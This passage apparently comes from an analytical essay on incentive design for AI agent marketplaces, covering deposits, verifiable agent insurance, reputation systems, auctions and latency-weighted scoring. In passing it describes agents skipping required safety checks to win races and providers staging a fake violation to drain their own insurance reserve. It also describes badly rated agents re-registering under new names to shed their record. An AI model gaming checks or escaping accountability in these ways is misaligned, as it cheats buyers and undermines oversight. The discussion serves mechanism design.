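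Even a small deposit can discourage reports that are unlikely to be valid when the prize is large. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests about $100 per report, because whoever pays the bounty currently bears the whole cost of evaluating false reports. If the bounty is $5,000, a report with a 1% chance of being valid earns its sender $50 on average without a deposit, but loses $49 on average if the sender forfeits a $100 deposit when the report is invalid.

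Such a deposit might have helped curl in July 2025, when only about 5% of the reports it had received that year were genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). It would have worked less well for the later reports from Anthropic's scanner, because most of those described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and the sender would have lost money for useful work.

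**Checks that miss errors.** If a check passes wrong answers at rate f, those answers earn the payment instead of a penalty, and the average penalty for a wrong answer falls from L to (1 − f)L − f. If L = 3 and f is 36%, the rough estimate for one set of software tests, the average penalty is about 1.6 and the floor drops from 75% to 61%.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, measured how well a deposit system detects broken promises, such as a promise to email only approved recipients. The agent's provider deposits a reserve in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that pays out by fixed rules) and keeps a log that shows whether it has been altered. A user who finds a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider must then send the log to an independent verifier within three days or lose the case. The user receives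 a fixed payout if the claim succeeds and loses the bond if it fails.

Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents kept better-structured records. It detected more than 90% of planted attacks, its best result, but Hua and colleagues could write promises to match those attacks, even specifying a particular phishing link. For customer-service agents that had to follow company policy, it detected 16% to 19% of violating runs, or 58% to 63% with better-structured records.

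About 7% of runs without a violation set off a false alarm. If the payment and a penalty of L = 3 both depended on a check with that error rate, an agent that was always right would lose about 30% of its pay.

The system covers only promises that a program can check from the log. It might show that a repair agent looked up the error code, but not that the diagnosis was sensible. Still, a reliable log would show whether an agent had run required safety checks, which would address one of the main dangers of a race. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that competing agents may skip expensive safety checks to win on price or latency, and recommends making some checks compulsory for sensitive tasks such as payments.

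In *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), anyone can challenge an answer by staking money against it. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger earns a reward and the agent loses its collateral. Further appeals can penalise verifiers who judged wrongly. Shi and Joo argue that correct answers are the equilibrium when the incentives are aligned. However, challengers earn rewards only if there are errors to find. If checking an answer costs $1 and exposing an error earns $10, checking is profitable only when more than a tenth of answers are wrong. A buyer who wants a lower error rate would have to pay for some checks whether or not they find errors.

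In Hua and colleagues' system, a provider could empty its own reserve before real users claimed from it. It would set up a session with itself, deliberately break a promice there, and collect the reserve as compensation. Everyone could see that the reserve was empty, so the provider would lose its reputation, but those users would get nothing.

Penalties can also keep good agents away. At λ = 1, a penalty of L = 3 cuts an agent's expected earnings per race from 50% of the payment to 12.5%, so an agent whose computing costs a fifth of the payment would leave. Some departures help, because fewer rivals mean a lower λ, but the agents that leave may not be the worst. In *MarketBench*, GPT-5.2 estimated its chance of success at 63% and succeeded 80.6% of the time. It would stay out of a market with a 75% floor, where it could have earned about 22 cents per dollar of payment before computing costs.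 Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance at 99% on a harder set of tasks and solved 22%. It would enter and keep losing more than $2 per dollar of payment until its owner noticed.

Deposits also tie up money. An agent working on a hundred $10 jobs at once would need $3,000 to back a penalty of three times the price (L = 3), which favours agents with wealthy owners over capable ones.

### Reputation, skill and pay in AI-Work

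An agent with a good reputation has future income to lose, so reputation can partly replace a deposit. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (December 2025, revised 2026) uses a simulated labour market, AI-Work, to show how reputation interacts with price and skill.

In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains. Training closes a tenth of the gap between the agent's skill and perfection, at the cost of that round's income. Nobody can observe skill directly. Clients see a public reputation based on past performance, and the platform ranks bids, with some random variation, by

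reputation^0.6 × (bid / budget)^(−0.4).

An agent can win by having a better reputation or by bidding less. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids 90% of the client's budget ties with one that has a reputation of 0.6 and bids 58%. Among the eight language models tested, GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market by combining the second-highest reputation with the lowest winning prices, at about 55% of the budget.

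Clients normally paid a flat fee, so poor work hurt an agent only through its reputation. Under performance-linked pay, clients paid the agreed price multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1. Average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66, with increases in every version of the market. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how persistent and noisy reputations were. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clients paying less for poor work rather than from better work.

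AI-Work does not model latency, and performance-linked pay would probably raise quality less in a race. An agent whose pay is proportional to quality expects to earn e^(−λt) q(t), the same amount as in the basic stopping rule, so it stops at the same time. A buyer who can grade quality on a scale could instead pay only for quality above a minimum. With a minimum of 75%, the agent stops when it would with a penalty of L = 3, and it doesn't need a deposit.

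AI-Work also tested what happens when the platform publishes each round's winning prices. Late in the simulation, winning bids averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices stayed secret, because agents could see what they had to undercut. As margins shrank, agents earned less from skill and trained less. Clients paid less, but the reduced training lowered future quality. A marketplace that wants the benefits of sealed bids should therefore be careful about publishing the winning price afterwards.

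Reputation can also concentrate work among a few agents, because one AI agent can take many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient (0 if all agents get equal shares, 1 if one gets everything) was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each.

### Agents that start again under a new name

Reputation protects buyers only if an agent can't easily escape a bad record. AI-Work gives newcomers the market's average reputation. Under one of its settings, old jobs lose weight so quickly that an agent's record never counts for more than about seven jobs. If the market average is 0.7, an agent that always scores 0.4 settles at a reputation of 0.44. In a real market that treated newcomers the same way, it could return to 0.7 by registering again.

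A badly rated agent may do better by registering again under a new name, which is often easy. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a new agent generates its own pair of cryptographic keys and can start with a default reputation. Claw Earn lets anyone with a funded account take part. After three ratings, an agent with fewer than three stars needs the buyer's approval to be selected, but a new agent can start tasks worth up to about $100 automatically.

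*AgentCity* (2026) requires a registration deposit of 1,000 tokens per agent, which makes it expensive to run many identities at once. But an agent gets the deposit back if it leaves with no work outstanding, so it can still discard a bad record and return. A nonrefundable registration fee would discourage this but would also keep out some honest newcomers.

### Auctions for the right to answer

An auction can assign a job before any work begins, so the winner can deliberate without risk of losing the job to a faster agent. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second-price auction in which each provider offers a level of quality at a price. The offer with the highest net value to the buyer wins, where net value is the dollar value of the quality minus the price. The buyer then pays the winner the dollar value of its quality minus the net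 value of the runner-up's offer.

In their example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the buyer. One provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1.00. The other can reach 50% for $0.50 or 95% for $10.00. Each does best to choose the option with the largest gap between value and cost, and to ask for exactly its cost. The first therefore offers 70% for $0.25, a gap of $1.15, and the second offers 50% for $0.50, a gap of $0.50. The first wins and receives the $1.40 value of its accuracy minus the second's $0.50 gap, which is $0.90. Asking for a higher price would not increase this payment, but might lose the job.

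The example also shows how agents can deliberate for too long. If providers charge their computing cost plus 25%, the first provider earns more by selling the 90% answer, and the buyer still prefers it to anything the rival offers. The extra accuracy is worth $0.40 but costs $0.75 to produce. The auction raises the combined gain from $0.80 to $1.15, but the buyer's share falls slightly, from $0.55 to $0.50, because only a weak rival holds the price down.

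*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a similar auction in which providers that meet a quality threshold compete on cost. Nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest qualifying provider, though buyers may pay more or less than today's fixed prices.

In October 2026, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the first-price version, in which the winner pays its own bid. The bid works much like a deposit. If an agent pays $0.60 for the chance to earn $1.00, it gains $0.40 when it is right and loses $0.60 when it is wrong, so it must be right at least 60% of the time to break even. Stronger competition raises both bids and the accuracy an agent needs, whereas in a race it shortens deliberation.

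When the winner pays its own bid, a strong agent can bid too low and lose. Suppose an agent that values a prompt at $0.60 bids $0.35 to leave itself a profit, and a rival that values it at $0.40 bids $0.38. The weaker agent wins, and the market loses a third of the achievable value. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so both agents do best by bidding their true values, and the stronger one wins. But agents have to trust the platform to report the second price honestly.

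Trivedi and colleagues prove that the general guarantee of about 63% of the achievable value improves if the best agent always has a credible rival. If the second-highest value is never below a fraction α of the expected top value, the auction keeps at least

1 − 1/e + α/e

of the achievable value, or about 82% when α is one half. A rival that is only usually present gives much less protection. If two agents reach 90% of the expected top value nine times out of ten, the guarantee stays at about 63%. With 16 such agents, it rises to about 84%.

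Simulated losses were far smaller. With 110 models bidding on more than 30,000 prompts, the auction kept 99.2% of the achievable value, and 98.8% when each agent chose the most damaging strategy available at little loss to itself. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average on that type kept 89.4%. Trivedi and colleagues also built four small markets for comparison. The largest loss among these was 5.1%, in the market with one strong general model and three weaker ones. The loss was 0.8% in the market with two strong models and two weak ones.

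All these results assume a reliable measure of quality, whether a test suite or a user's thumbs up. The simulation also scored agents with the same success estimates they used to bid, so none was overconfident. The 99.2% figure therefore shows that low bidding does little harm, but it excludes losses from misjudged ability and faulty checks, which may be much larger.

### When the buyer wants speed

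Some answers lose value with time. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, give the example of a traffic alert that arrives after the vehicle has passed. They multiply a task's value by a factor that shrinks with delay and falls to zero after the deadline.

A scoring auction can use a formula like this to rank offers. Suppose an immediate correct diagnosis is worth $100, and one agent offers 67% accuracy in 4 seconds while another offers 91% in 17 seconds. For an ordinary repair, the faster offer is worth $64 and the slower one $77, so the slower agent wins unless it charges at least $13 more. For a flooded kitchen, the faster offer is worth $44 and the slower one $17, so the faster agent wins if the prices are equal. In both cases, answering a millisecond before a rival is worth almost nothing.

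The choice of formula matters. Zhou and colleagues subtract a combined measure of price and slowness from confidence. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that subtracting latency can let a poor provider win by being fast, and proposes

quality / (1 + latency / latency budget).

Suppose one agent answers at once with 10% accuracy, another takes 18 seconds and reaches 90%, and the latency budget is 20 seconds. Subtracting latency as a share of the budget from quality gives the fast agent 0.10 and the slow one 0. Dividing quality by one plus that share gives them 0.10 and 0.47. But with a budget of two seconds, the slow agent would score lower than the fast one even under division, at 0.09.

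Buyers can also compete for speed themselves. In *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), users bid for faster service when a model provider has more requests than it can handle at once. The people who want speed pay for it, and the auction can run without anyone judging the quality of answers.

Sellers who promise a delivery time need a reason to promise one they can meet. Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, use stakes for this purpose in a market for computing time. Their providers commit to a period of availability instead of a completion time. Each job goes to the cheapest free provider whose stated period is long enough. That provider receives the next-cheapest one's asking price or the market price, whichever is lower. If its true availability is too short for the job, it pays a penalty larger than any job's payment.

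Suppose one provider is available for two hours at $3 an hour, another for four hours at $1 an hour, and the market price is $5. If a two-hour job went to the provider with the shortest availability that covered it, the four-hour provider could improve its chances by claiming to be available for only two hours. Under Zang and Andrade's rule, the four-hour provider wins by telling the truth and receives $3 an hour. If a four-hour job arrives next, no provider is left to take it. In the worst case, the rule serves half as many jobs as the best matching would.

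The penalty works as intended because the model assumes that the market detects every false claim. If the market detected one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the profit from an undetected claim.

A similar stake could back a promised answer time, which anyone can check. *AgentCity*, for example, takes 50 tokens from an agent that misses a deadline. But a penalty for lateness also encourages an agent that is running out of time to submit whatever it has. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a missed deadline costs D, both as multiples of the payment. The lowest probability of being right at which an agent will submit at the deadline then falls from L/(1 + L) to (L − D)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and D = 1, it falls from 75% to 50%. A marketplace that wants accurate answers should therefore let agents withdraw cheaply.

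### What each rule has to observe

| Rule | What somebody must observe | Who bears the cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer to pass a check | Arrival order and whether the answer passes | The buyer if the check misses the error; otherwise the agent loses its work |
| Penalty with a deposit | Whether the answer is wrong, with enough evidence to settle a dispute | The agent, up to the deposit |
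| Reputation | The quality of past work and whether the agent is the same one | The current buyer, then the agent through lost work |
| Performance-linked pay | How good the answer is, on a scale | The agent loses pay, and the buyer bears any further harm |
| Paying for the right to answer | The quality of the delivered answer | The agent, up to its bid and computing costs |
| Scoring auction | Promised and actual quality and delivery time | The buyer, unless a stake or the payment depends on the result |
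| Staked delivery time | When the answer arrives | The agent for lateness, the buyer for mistakes |

Arrival order is much easier to observe than quality, which may be one reason first-come rules are common. Rewards for accuracy also have to be delayed until the accuracy is known. If the dishwasher's owner learns whether the diagnosis was right only after the repair, the marketplace has to hold the agent's deposit until then. For advice that nobody can ever confirm, a deposit can still back promises about how the agent works, such as a promise to look up the error code before giving a quote.
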